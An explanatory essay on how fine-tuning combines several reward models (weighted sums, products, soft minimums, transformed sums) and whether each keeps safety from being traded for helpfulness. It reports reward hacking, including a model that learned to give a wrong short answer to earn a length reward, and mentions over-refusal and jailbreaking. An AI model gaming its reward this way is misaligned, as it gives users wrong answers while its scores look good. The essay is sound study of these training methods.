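# Can fine-tuning with several reward models keep safety from being traded for helpfulness or accuracy?

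## How several reward models are combined, and what protection could mean

To build a chat model, developers first train a language model to predict text in a very large corpus. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its parameters further using feedback on whole responses, until it follows instructions, answers accurately and declines to help with crimes. Much of that fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a response to a prompt, a reward model scores the response, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

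A reward model scores one quality of a response. It is usually a language model, though it can be a simple program such as a checker for maths answers. Developers want several qualities at once, so they run several reward models and combine the scores into a single number, the aggregate. The training algorithm uses only the aggregate, which it tries to maximise. If the aggregate is a sum, a high helpfulness score can make up for a low safety score. Researchers have proposed other ways of combining the scores, but they disagree about whether any of them keeps a model safe, partly because they mean different things by protection.

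### Where the scores come from

OpenAI set out the standard recipe for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yields pairs, with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, and the reward model r learns by minimising, over all the pairs,

> loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

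where x is the prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response pulls ahead. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that a person would choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time; a gap of 2 amounts to 88%.

When a reward model learns from comparisons, its loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero or maximum. OpenAI shifted its scores so that responses written by the contractors averaged zero. The choice of zero matters when someone multiplies the scores from two reward models or takes the lower one.

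Such a reward model is also only about as reliable as the people who supplied its training data. OpenAI split its contractors into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models picked the left-out group's preferred response 69.6% of the time, while the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

Developers often train safety reward models on labels instead of comparisons. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe". Its helpfulness reward model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses shuffled, and the company kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

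Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a written safety policy into yes-or-no propositions, for example that the response contains a short apology, or that it uses judgmental language about the user. A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a response. A linear formula combines about twenty such features into a safety reward, which is added during training to the score of a reward model for helpfulness alone. Against hand-labelled responses, the largest grader reached an average accuracy of 94% and the smallest 44%, so the choice of grader matters a great deal.

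### Training the policy

Given an aggregate g, the developer looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

> g(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. Here π₀ is the model before this round of training. The term with β is the KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another). It charges the policy for making a response much more probable than it was at the start, and β sets the price.

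The penalty exists because reward models are unreliable. Without it, a policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes until it produces nonsense that scores highly (*RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). The penalty also keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful (*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, 2023).

The best policy under this objective has a closed form, which Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, restate for an aggregate of helpfulness and safety:

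> π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( g(x, y) / β )

The formula multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's aggregate reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This resembles Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Training makes unsafe responses less likely, but any response the starting model could produce keeps some probability, however badly it scores.

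In practice, the KL penalty restrains the policy much more in some recipes than in others. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used a β of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 and replaced the reference model π₀ with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from π₀ in stages. Some recent recipes, including the one in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), have no KL penalty.

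The algorithm in most of the recent work is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt it samples a group of n responses from the current policy (64 in that work, 16 for DeepSeek-R1), scores each one, and computes an advantage for each:

> Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ) ) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i and std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training then raises the probability of every token in a response if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing these probabilities a lot. Older methods needed a second large model to estimate the expected reward for a given prompt, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

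A GRPO reward is always relative to the other responses in the group. With several reward models, the rewards can be standardised before or after they are added. The usual way is to add them first and standardise the total, but this loses information. *GDPO* (2026) points out that a pair of responses with totals of 0 and 2 then gets the same advantages as a pair with totals of 0 and 1. It instead standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results.

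### Where helpfulness and safety conflict

On most prompts, such as a question about the capital of France, the most helpful answer is also safe. Helpfulness and safety can conflict when a request has both a legitimate and a harmful use. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the current, battery type and wire length needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. Someone staging a firework display needs to know this, but so does someone building a bomb, and the wording doesn't show which of them is asking. A more exact answer would help either of them more.

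OpenAI's o3 model, which had learned to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, answered in full. When the researchers made the wording slightly more suspicious, o3 refused, although the facts requested were the same. GPT-5, which was trained on the safety of its answer rather than the user's intent, withheld the figures, pointed to the fire codes and the manufacturer's data sheet, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

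For openly malicious requests, the conflict between safety and helpfulness depends on how the developer defines helpfulness. Mu and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward model on comparisons that contained no unsafe requests, so it was not trained to give lower scores to competent answers to malicious requests. Yuan and colleagues gave helpfulness credit to clear refusals that offered useful alternatives, which removes part of the conflict before the scores are combined.

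Zhang and colleagues observe that a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless, while a model that tries to answer everything will sometimes do harm. OpenAI faced this tradeoff with InstructGPT in 2022 and put off resolving it. Its developers prioritized helpfulness in training, then asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation because these were what the company really cared about.

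### How a weighted sum trades

Take two answers to the fireworks question, with made-up scores between 0 and 1. Response A supplies every figure, while Response B explains the principle in general terms and refers the user to certified equipment.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Response B | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

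A scores higher than B under the average, but lower under the product and the minimum. The product and the minimum are conjunctive aggregates: the total is low whenever any single score is low. The soft minimum is also conjunctive, and *RVPO* (2026) gives a formula for it that moves from the average to the minimum as a parameter k grows.

Averaging the rewards puts A ahead by only 0.025, but GRPO can amplify that gap. If the group contained only these two responses, A would get an advantage of +1 and B −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap. Without the division, the advantages would be +0.0125 and −0.0125. Standardising each reward separately, as in *GDPO*, gives A +1 for helpfulness and −1 for safety, and B the reverse, so the two tie and neither is favoured.

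With a KL penalty, how strongly training favours one response over the other depends on the same margins. If the starting model was equally likely to write either response and β is 0.1, the closed form above shows that the average makes A about 1.3 times as likely as B. The product makes B 3.7 times as likely as A, and the minimum makes it 33 times as likely. If β is 0.01 instead, the average makes A 12 times as likely as B.

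An average is a weighted sum with equal weights, and weighted sums are the normal way to combine reward models. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes choosing weights that add up to one, training a model on the weighted total, then repeating with other weights to obtain a family of models with different trade-offs. This is a sensible design for serving users with different priorities, because the weights are meant to let one reward be traded for another at a set rate.

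Putting more weight on safety can offer some protection, but only if the scores have an upper limit. In the example, B overtakes A once safety has more than about 53% of the weight. At 80%, even the largest possible gain in helpfulness, from 0 to 1, offsets a safety loss of at most 0.25. Scores that come from comparisons have no upper limit, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset any safety loss.

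Conjunctive aggregates have a scale problem of their own. Adding 0.5 to both safety scores in the table leaves the comparison loss unchanged, and the average still ranks A higher by 0.025. But the minimum now ranks A higher too (0.70 against 0.55), as does the product (0.70 against about 0.61). Anyone using a product or a minimum therefore has to define what a score of zero means on each scale, because the comparisons don't determine it.

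*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in simply adding the reward scores. Good scores on other qualities can hide a dangerously low one, and the sum rewards improving a quality that is already satisfactory as much as improving one that is unacceptable. With fixed weights, very different sets of scores can also have the same total. According to *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this steers the policy during training towards whichever reward is easiest to earn.

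In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in which the model loses accuracy. They trained a small model with one point for a correct answer and one point for a response under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a model trained on correctness alone reached the correct answer, 4, in 205 tokens. The model trained on the sum of the two rewards answered "1" in 8 tokens. A correct long response and a wrong short one each earn one point, but the short one is much easier to produce.

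A total reward written as a sum does not always allow such a trade. DeepSeek-R1's total reward is a sum, but each general prompt belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the corresponding reward model scored the response. A high helpfulness score therefore could not offset a low safety score. The drawback is that on safety prompts, the safety score did not reward useful answers.

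### Three meanings of protection

A claim that some method "protects safety" can mean at least three things.

Protection can mean that no single response wins with a low safety score. In the table, the product and the minimum achieve this, but the average does not. The guarantee is weaker than it looks because GRPO compares a response only with others to the same prompt. Suppose four responses to a difficult prompt are all unsafe, with minimum scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The last one gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes it more likely even though it is unsafe. A conjunctive aggregate, such as the product or the minimum, can rank a safe and helpful response highest only if the policy has produced one.

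Protection can also mean that the rate of unsafe responses over all prompts stays low. Most evaluations measure this. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, generated four responses to each, and had a model grade every response as safe or unsafe. The rate can be low even when some individual responses are very bad, and it depends on the mix of prompts. A model can also achieve a low rate by refusing too much, so Yuan and colleagues also report how helpful the safe responses are.

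Protection can also mean that actual safety is preserved, not only the safety score. A response with a safety score of 0.9 may still be dangerous if the reward model fails to detect the danger. Li and colleagues define a true reward that the training algorithm cannot access, and use the term multi-reward hacking for cases where the policy with the best aggregate reward has a lower true reward than some alternative. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because it found that longer use could lead to such hacking.

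A method can protect safety in one of these senses and fail in another, so the sections that follow check each claim of protection against all three.

### Three views

*A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) lists the rules in use for combining scores: weighted sums, products, safety gates that override the other goals, and strict orders of priority. There are three main positions in the dispute over these rules. The first is that the combined score should fall whenever any single score is low, so that no strength can make up for a serious weakness. The second is that safety needs explicit priority, either through a constraint, which sets a threshold that the safety measure must meet while training maximises helpfulness, or through gating, which gives credit for helpfulness only once a response is safe. The third is that both approaches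 protect the scores, but the property the scores are meant to measure can decline while they rise.

The first two positions both prefer B to A, but they differ on a curt refusal. If the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, its product and minimum are both 0.10, which puts it below A, the response with the dangerous detail, at 0.20. A conjunctive aggregate penalizes low helpfulness as heavily as low safety. A constraint that required a safety score of at least 0.5 from every response would exclude A and allow the refusal, and the ranking that Zhang and colleagues propose also puts a safe but unhelpful response above a harmful and detailed one. Both positions take the safety scores of 0.2 and 1.0 at face value, which people who hold the remaining view are unwilling to do.

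## The case for making every low score lower the total

People who favour conjunctive aggregates object that a weighted sum lets a high helpfulness score offset a low safety score. They want answers that are both useful and harmless, and being very useful doesn't make a dangerous answer harmless. *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, calls this kind of offsetting "constraint neglect".

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas made this argument before it was applied to chat models, in their 2021 paper *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They argued that when people hold a value for its own sake, nobody can say precisely how much of it is worth giving up for another. They wanted a rule that mostly improves whichever value is doing worst. If the scores represent moral theories that might be correct, such a rule avoids outcomes that are terrible under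 any of them. It is also a rule of fairness when each score represents one person's preferences. They started from maximin, which chooses the option whose worst feature is least bad, and added loss aversion, which counts a loss for more than a gain of the same size.

Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert add in a companion essay, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, that each objective can serve as a safeguard against the others. An agent that maximised only human happiness might keep people comfortable but confined. A separate score for autonomy would fall if it did.

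Any formula that combines two scores into one number implies a trade-off between the values they measure, even if no precise trade-off between those values exists. The conjunctive formulas differ in how that implied trade-off changes as safety gets worse.

### The exchange rate

The total score g depends on a helpfulness score h and a safety score s. The derivative ∂g/∂s is how fast the total rises with safety when helpfulness is fixed. Dividing it by ∂g/∂h gives an exchange rate, which for small changes is how much helpfulness must rise per unit of safety lost to keep the total the same. In a weighted sum, both derivatives are fixed weights, so the exchange rate is the same whether a response is nearly harmless or extremely dangerous.

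Under the product, it depends on the scores:

> g = h · s,  ∂g/∂s = h,  ∂g/∂h = s,  exchange rate = h / s

When helpfulness (h) is 0.5 and safety (s) is 0.1, h must rise by about 0.056 to offset a 0.01 loss in s and keep their product the same. When both scores are 0.5, a rise of about 0.01 is enough. When h is 0.1 and s is 0.5, h needs to rise by only about 0.002. Losses in the lower score therefore take larger gains to offset, but if a response is safe but useless, a small gain in helpfulness can make up for a larger loss of safety.

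As s approaches zero, the exchange rate grows without limit because the reward for extra helpfulness shrinks to zero while the reward for extra safety stays at h. If h is also near zero, making a response safer barely raises its reward.

The geometric mean, √(h · s), ranks responses exactly as the product does and has the same exchange rate. But its derivative with respect to safety is ½√(h/s), which grows without limit as safety approaches zero. With h at 0.5, raising safety from 0 to 0.1 or from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05 to the product. The geometric mean rises by 0.22 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Since training maximises an average over many responses, using the geometric mean places more weight on improving the worst ones than using the product does.

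In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) use a geometric mean to train language models that redesign drug molecules, and describe it as a differentiable logical "AND". They argue that an ordinary average pushes training towards excellence in one property at the expense of another. This follows if the best achievable combinations curve inward. Suppose the best achievable pairs of helpfulness (h) and safety (s) satisfy √h + √s = 1. The average is then highest for a response that scores 1 on one quality and 0 on the other, while the geometric mean is highest for the balanced response, which scores only 0.25 on each. If the best pairs satisfy h² + s² = 1 instead, both measures favour the balanced response, which scores about 0.71 on each quality. The case against the average is therefore strongest where balanced responses score poorly on both qualities.

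### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

The best-known use of the product of scores is in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues built on the safety training that OpenAI had used for its o1 and o3 models. That training has two stages. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, that has a written policy. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the prompt and the policy, reasons about them and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The model being trained then learns to produce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone.

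GPT-5 had three options, while o3 could only comply or refuse. It could fully answer a harmless request. If the policy restricted the content without banning it, GPT-5 could give general guidance with no operational detail. If it couldn't safely help even in part, it was to decline politely, explain briefly and suggest alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward r = h · s, where h is the helpfulness score and s is the safety score. Both reward models take the prompt and the final answer as input. The safety score is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a borderline or minor one. Zero therefore has a fixed meaning, which it lacks in a reward model trained only on comparisons.

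The reward model gives one helpfulness score, which is high if the answer does well on either direct or indirect helpfulness. Direct helpfulness is how well the answer does what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness is how well it serves the user's wellbeing and underlying goals through relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal.

Whether the product ranks a refusal above a dangerous answer depends largely on how indirectly helpful the refusal is. In the fireworks example, a curt refusal scores 0.1, below the dangerous full answer's 0.2. A refusal like GPT-5's, which offers safe alternatives, might score 0.6 for indirect helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, giving a product of 0.6, well above the dangerous answer.

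Grading safety violations by severity also matters. If the safety score could only be 0 or 1, the product would be a form of gating, because helpfulness would count only for answers that passed. With grades, training can still favour a mild violation over a severe one when every sampled answer breaks the policy. However, an answer with a small violation can also outscore a fully compliant one if it is more helpful. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.9 scores 0.81, while a fully compliant answer with h = 0.8 scores 0.80. Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness "while strictly adhering to safety-policy constraints", but the product enforces those constraints less strictly than that unless the violation is severe.

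OpenAI also rewrote the policy on wrongdoing that the safety score depends on. Under the old version, the test was whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for a crime. The test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, for instance through step-by-step procedures, troubleshooting or sensitive data. A broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use is now acceptable. One exception still depends on intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

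### A sum that acts as a logical AND

A developer who wants to keep adding scores can transform them first. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a transformation from a statement of what training is for. Suppose every response is either good or bad. The ideal policy would write what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, its probability for each response is proportional to

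> π₀(y | x) · P(good | x, y)

Raising the second factor to the power 1/β lets the developer adjust how strongly training favours good responses. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀ by exp(g/β), as the closed form in the previous section shows. The two multipliers are equal exactly when g is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good.

To get that probability from a reward model trained on comparisons, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response. With h₀ and s₀ as the reference's scores for helpfulness and safety, the comparison model gives pₕ = σ(h − h₀) and pₛ = σ(s − s₀). If the two judgements are independent, the probability that the response is good in both respects is pₕ · pₛ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

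> g = log σ(h − h₀) + log σ(s − s₀)

The derivative of the total with respect to the original safety score is 1 − pₛ, the probability that a rater would consider the reference safer. It is close to 0 when the response scores far above the reference on safety, ½ when the two score the same, and close to 1 when the response scores far below. To keep the total unchanged, a small drop in the original safety score must be offset by a rise in the original helpfulness score that is (1 − pₛ)/(1 − pₕ) times as large.

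Wang and colleagues compare two responses, one with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, and a second with a 99% chance on one quality and a 45% chance on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total, so ordinary addition ranks them equally. The probability of being good on both qualities is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, and with β = 1 the transformed reward favours the first by a factor of about 1.8. If safety is the second response's weak quality, offsetting a small further loss of safety would take a gain in helpfulness about 55 times as large.

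The protection is weaker when both scores are far below their references. Both derivatives are then close to 1, so a gain in helpfulness offsets a roughly equal loss in safety, as in a plain sum.

The transformation also limits the reward for improving responses that are already good. With β = 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the response ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only about 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the raw reward would produce a tenfold shift based on noise.

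Scores from reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero, so the method subtracts the score of a reference response. Adding 5 to every safety score then changes nothing, because the reference's score also rises by 5. The choice of reference also replaces the weights. A lower reference for helpfulness makes that term level off sooner, so training concentrates on safety. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the prompt. They lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile when they trained a policy on both qualities, because the harder joint task already keeps the rewards from levelling off too early.

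The independence assumption is the weakest step. Wang and colleagues admit that the probability that a response is good in every respect can't be calculated from separate scores without some such assumption. It requires that, for a given prompt and response, knowing whether a rater finds the response helpful doesn't help predict whether they find it safe. Suppose half of the raters think a licensed professional asked the fireworks question and consider the full answer both helpful and safe, while the other half suspect a bomb-maker and consider it neither. Each probability is 0.5, so their product is 0.25, even though half of the raters consider the answer both helpful and safe. This kind of disagreement seems most likely for ambiguous requests, where safety and helpfulness conflict most.

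### Diminishing returns from economics

Maura-Rivero and colleagues took their transformation from the Inada conditions, economists' assumptions about how much people benefit from a good such as bread. More bread is always better, but each extra loaf adds less benefit than the one before. That added benefit approaches zero as a person's supply becomes unlimited and grows without limit as the supply runs out. A function with these properties would give the most credit for raising a very low score and little for raising a high one.

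A standard function of this kind is U(c) = (c¹⁻ᵞ − 1)/(1 − γ), which becomes ln c when γ = 1. The parameter γ controls how quickly the benefit of more falls off. The logarithm only works for positive numbers, whereas a reward score can be negative, so the Inada Reward Transformation switches to a straight line below a threshold τ:

> T(r) = U(r − τ + 1) if r > τ
>
> T(r) = b · (r − τ) if r ≤ τ

Above the threshold τ, the derivative is (r − τ + 1)⁻ᵞ, which shrinks towards zero as r increases. Below it, the derivative is b. Maura-Rivero and colleagues chose γ = 1, b = 2 and τ = 0 after searching a small grid of settings. They transformed only the harmlessness score before adding it to the helpfulness score.

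With those settings, it takes two units of helpfulness to offset the loss of one unit of harmlessness below the threshold, however bad the response already is. At a harmlessness score of 3, it takes a quarter of a unit. The straight line therefore violates the Inada condition that matters most for safety, that marginal utility must grow without limit as the supply runs out. Below the threshold, the rule is a weighted sum with double weight on harmlessness, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can still offset any loss of harmlessness.

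Transforming both scores gives more protection. If helpfulness is already 4 units above its threshold, an extra unit adds only a fifth of a point. At that rate, the number of extra units of helpfulness needed to offset one unit of harmlessness below its threshold rises to 10. But the logarithm never levels off, so in this version too, enough helpfulness can still make up for a low harmlessness score.

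Smith and colleagues do make the penalty steepen as a score falls. Their preferred function, with its scaling factor set to 1, is

> f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x > 0
>
> f(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ if x ≤ 0

Smith and colleagues apply a function to each score and average the results. Its derivative is 1/(x + 1) for positive scores and e⁻ˣ for negative ones, so it is about 2.7 at −1 and 20 at −3. For an option with a safety score of −3 and a performance score of 1, offsetting a small further loss of safety would take a gain in performance about 40 times as large. The function is zero at zero and keeps the sign of every score, because Smith and colleagues want an agent to be able to compare each action with doing nothing.

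Smith and colleagues also tested a rule that treats safety and performance differently. The performance score is added to the total unchanged. The alignment score x, which is zero when nothing has gone wrong and negative otherwise, is added as −x². This penalty gets steeper as violations grow, but its slope starts at zero, so a violation of 0.1 lowers the total by only 0.01. They acknowledge that a slight sacrifice of alignment can raise the total under this rule.

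### From the average to the minimum

The strict minimum counts only the lowest score, so its derivative is 1 with respect to that score and 0 with respect to the others. Smith and colleagues avoided it because, with dozens of objectives, almost any action is bad for at least one of them, and an agent would usually do nothing. They call this decision paralysis, and suggest that the agent could ask a human for guidance when it happens. For a chat model, the closest thing to doing nothing is a curt refusal, which gets a low total under the minimum because its helpfulness score is low.

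The soft minimum in *RVPO* is less severe. For m scores z₁ to zₘ it is

> g = −(1/k) · ln( (e^(−k z₁) + … + e^(−k zₘ)) / m )

and its derivative with respect to score zᵢ is

> wᵢ = e^(−k zᵢ) / (e^(−k z₁) + … + e^(−k zₘ))

These derivatives are positive and add up to 1, so they act as weights, with more weight on lower scores. As one score falls far below the rest, its weight approaches 1.

When k is close to zero, the soft minimum is close to an ordinary average of the scores. For each score z, e^(−kz) is close to 1 − kz, so the average inside the logarithm is close to 1 − kμ, where μ is the mean score. The logarithm of that is close to −kμ, and multiplying by −1/k gives approximately μ.

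For large k, call the lowest score L and take it outside the logarithm:

> g = L − (1/k) · ln( average of e^(−k(zᵢ − L)) )

The lowest score contributes 1 to that average, and every other score contributes between 0 and 1. The average therefore lies between 1/m and 1, and the total lies between L and L + (ln m)/k. As k grows, the total approaches L, the lowest score.

Between the two limits, the soft minimum behaves roughly like an average with a penalty for unevenness. Write each score as μ + δᵢ. The deviations δᵢ average zero and their squares average v, the variance. Expanding e^(−kδᵢ) to second order gives an average of about 1 + k²v/2, and so

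> g ≈ μ − (k/2) · v

The approximation is accurate only when k times each score's deviation from the mean is small. For scores of 2 and −1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 2.25. With k = 0.5, the approximation gives −0.06 and the exact formula gives −0.02. With k = 2, the approximation gives −1.75, which is below the lower score, while the exact formula gives −0.65.

Apple's researchers also tried subtracting the variance of the scores directly from their mean, with a coefficient they set to 1 for medical questions. With that coefficient, raising a score that is already more than half a unit above the mean increases the variance penalty by more than it increases the mean, so a response could lose reward by becoming more accurate. The soft minimum avoids this because its weights are always positive.

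Under the soft minimum, the exchange rate between helpfulness (h) and safety (s) is e^(k(h − s)), so it depends on the gap between the two scores. In the medical experiments, Apple's researchers raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. With helpfulness 2 units above safety, a unit of safety is worth 2.7 units of helpfulness when k is 0.5 and 55 when k is 2.

### How much helpfulness can buy

An exchange rate between safety and helpfulness describes only small changes in their scores. A developer will also want to know whether enough helpfulness could make up for a large loss of safety. That depends on whether a low safety score limits how high the total can go, however helpful the response is.

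| Rule | Exchange rate | Derivative for safety as safety falls | Ceiling on the total at safety s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, unbounded scores | 1 | stays at ½ | none |
| Product, scores from 0 to 1 | h / s | stays at h | s |
| Geometric mean, scores from 0 to 1 | h / s | grows without limit | √s |
| Log-sigmoid sum | (1 − pₛ) / (1 − pₕ) | approaches 1 | log pₛ |
| Inada, safety transformed, below threshold | 2 | stays at 2 | none |
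| Soft maximin, with s < 0 < h | e⁻ˢ · (h + 1) | grows without limit | none |
| Soft minimum of two scores | e^(k(h − s)) | approaches 1 | s + (ln 2)/k |
| Minimum | unlimited if s < h, 0 if s > h | stays at 1 | s |

Under the product, the response with h = 0.5 and s = 0.1 has a total of 0.05. If its safety halves to 0.05, only a perfect helpfulness score restores the total, and no score can offset a larger loss. Under the soft minimum with k = 2, a response that starts with both scores at zero can recover from a safety loss of up to 0.35. Smith and colleagues' function sets no such limit, but offsetting a fall in safety from 0 to −3 would take a performance score of about 190 million. For the same fall, the version of the Inada transformation that its designers trained would need a gain of only 6.

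Only the strict minimum fully prevents gains in other scores from offsetting a loss in the lowest one. When safety is lowest, any loss of safety lowers the total, no matter how much helpfulness improves. But if helpfulness is lower, the policy can still raise the total by trading safety for helpfulness. For example, a response with h = 0.3 and s = 0.9 has a total of 0.3. If the policy gives up 0.3 of safety to gain 0.3 of helpfulness, both scores become 0.6 and the total doubles.

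Taking the lower of two scores also assumes that they are comparable, so that a safety score of 0.4 is about as bad as a helpfulness score of 0.4. Suppose a developer marks safety out of 1 and helpfulness out of 10. Response B from the fireworks example scores 5.5 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety, and a bland response scores 2 and 0.65. The bland response has the higher minimum because safety is the lower score for both responses. B still has the higher product, since multiplying every helpfulness score by 10 doesn't change how the products rank.

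The softer rules also depend on the scale of the rewards. In a grid world where an agent had to push a box without trapping it in a corner, Smith and colleagues divided the alignment reward by 100. The average result during learning with their preferred function fell from 11.1 to −15.2. A rival rule with an explicit threshold did just as badly, so conjunctive rules are not the only ones with this weakness.

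To make scores comparable, OpenAI has its graders use fixed scales from 0 to 1, Wang and colleagues convert each score into a probability of beating a reference, and Gao and colleagues pass each molecular property through a sigmoid that gives 0.5 at the target value. The sigmoid's steepness depends on how large an improvement counts as meaningful for that property. Gao and colleagues need positive numbers for the geometric mean because multiplying two bad scores such as −2 and −3 would give a positive 6.

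Apple's researchers standardise each reward within each group of responses, as *GDPO* does. A safety score of zero then means the response is average for its group, so a dangerous response can have a positive score if the others are worse.

Whether a formula counts as conjunctive can depend on the scale of the scores. The logarithm of h · s is log h + log s, so multiplying two scores, h and s, ranks responses identically to adding their logarithms. *RVPO* shows that, by the same identity, averaging standardised rewards is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their exponentials. A reader therefore needs to know what the scores measure, as well as how the developer combines them, to tell what a formula protects.

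### What the holders claim

The central claim is that these rules focus training on whatever a response does worst, because improving that raises the total most. The Inada transformation does this only in part. Wang and colleagues, Maura-Rivero and colleagues, and Yuan and colleagues all report better combinations of safety and helpfulness in the models they trained.

Smith and colleagues also hope that a conjunctive rule will protect against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people or machines optimise it. They argue that if no single objective can dominate, no single measure will be optimised too hard. They say only that this "may help", and they assume the measures are somewhat uncorrelated. If two reward models share a blind spot, a response that exploits it can raise both scores, leaving no low score to reduce the total.

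None of the groups claims that the rule corrects a faulty reward model. According to *RVPO*, the soft minimum may even amplify noise, because it concentrates on the lowest score even when the reward model that gave it is wrong. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that their method depends on the quality of the preference data, doesn't guarantee overall safety and may leave a model open to jailbreaking, where users write prompts to get around its safety training.

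A conjunctive total is still a single number for training to maximise. A commenter on Smith and colleagues' essay asked whether their method was just ordinary reinforcement learning with a more complicated objective. A co-author replied that their agents combine the objectives when choosing an action, but accepted that the description would fit if the objectives were combined in the reward. The language-model methods combine them during training, either in the reward or in the advantage computed from it.

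The soft minimum in *RVPO* also gives the most weight to the lowest standardised score, whether that score measures safety or formatting. Tripling the safety reward before standardising makes no difference, because standardising divides the factor out. A developer can apply weights after standardising, but must then decide how much more important safety is than the other goals.

Smith and colleagues preferred a continuous trade-off to a threshold partly because a developer may not know the right threshold in advance. But one of them, replying to a comment on the essay, suggested combining the two approaches. A conjunctive rule would govern trade-offs among the safety objectives and, separately, among the performance objectives, while safety as a whole would take priority over performance.

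## The case for giving safety explicit priority

People who want safety to come first object that a conjunctive aggregate treats helpfulness and safety symmetrically, so a safe answer can score poorly because it is unhelpful. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety, while an answer that seriously violates the safety policy scores 0.9 and 0.2. The product is 0.10 for the refusal and 0.18 for the violation. If the starting model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, the best policy under the product writes the violation 2.2 times as often as the refusal.

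Defenders of the product reply that a well-explained refusal earns enough credit for indirect helpfulness to outscore the violation. But a fully safe refusal beats this violation only if its helpfulness score is above 0.18, so the helpfulness grader must be designed to reward refusals. The result also depends on the safety grader. If it gave the violation 0.05 instead of 0.2, the product would be 0.045 and even the bare refusal would win. OpenAI's scale gives severe or definite violations a zero, so the objection applies mainly to violations that the grader scores too leniently.

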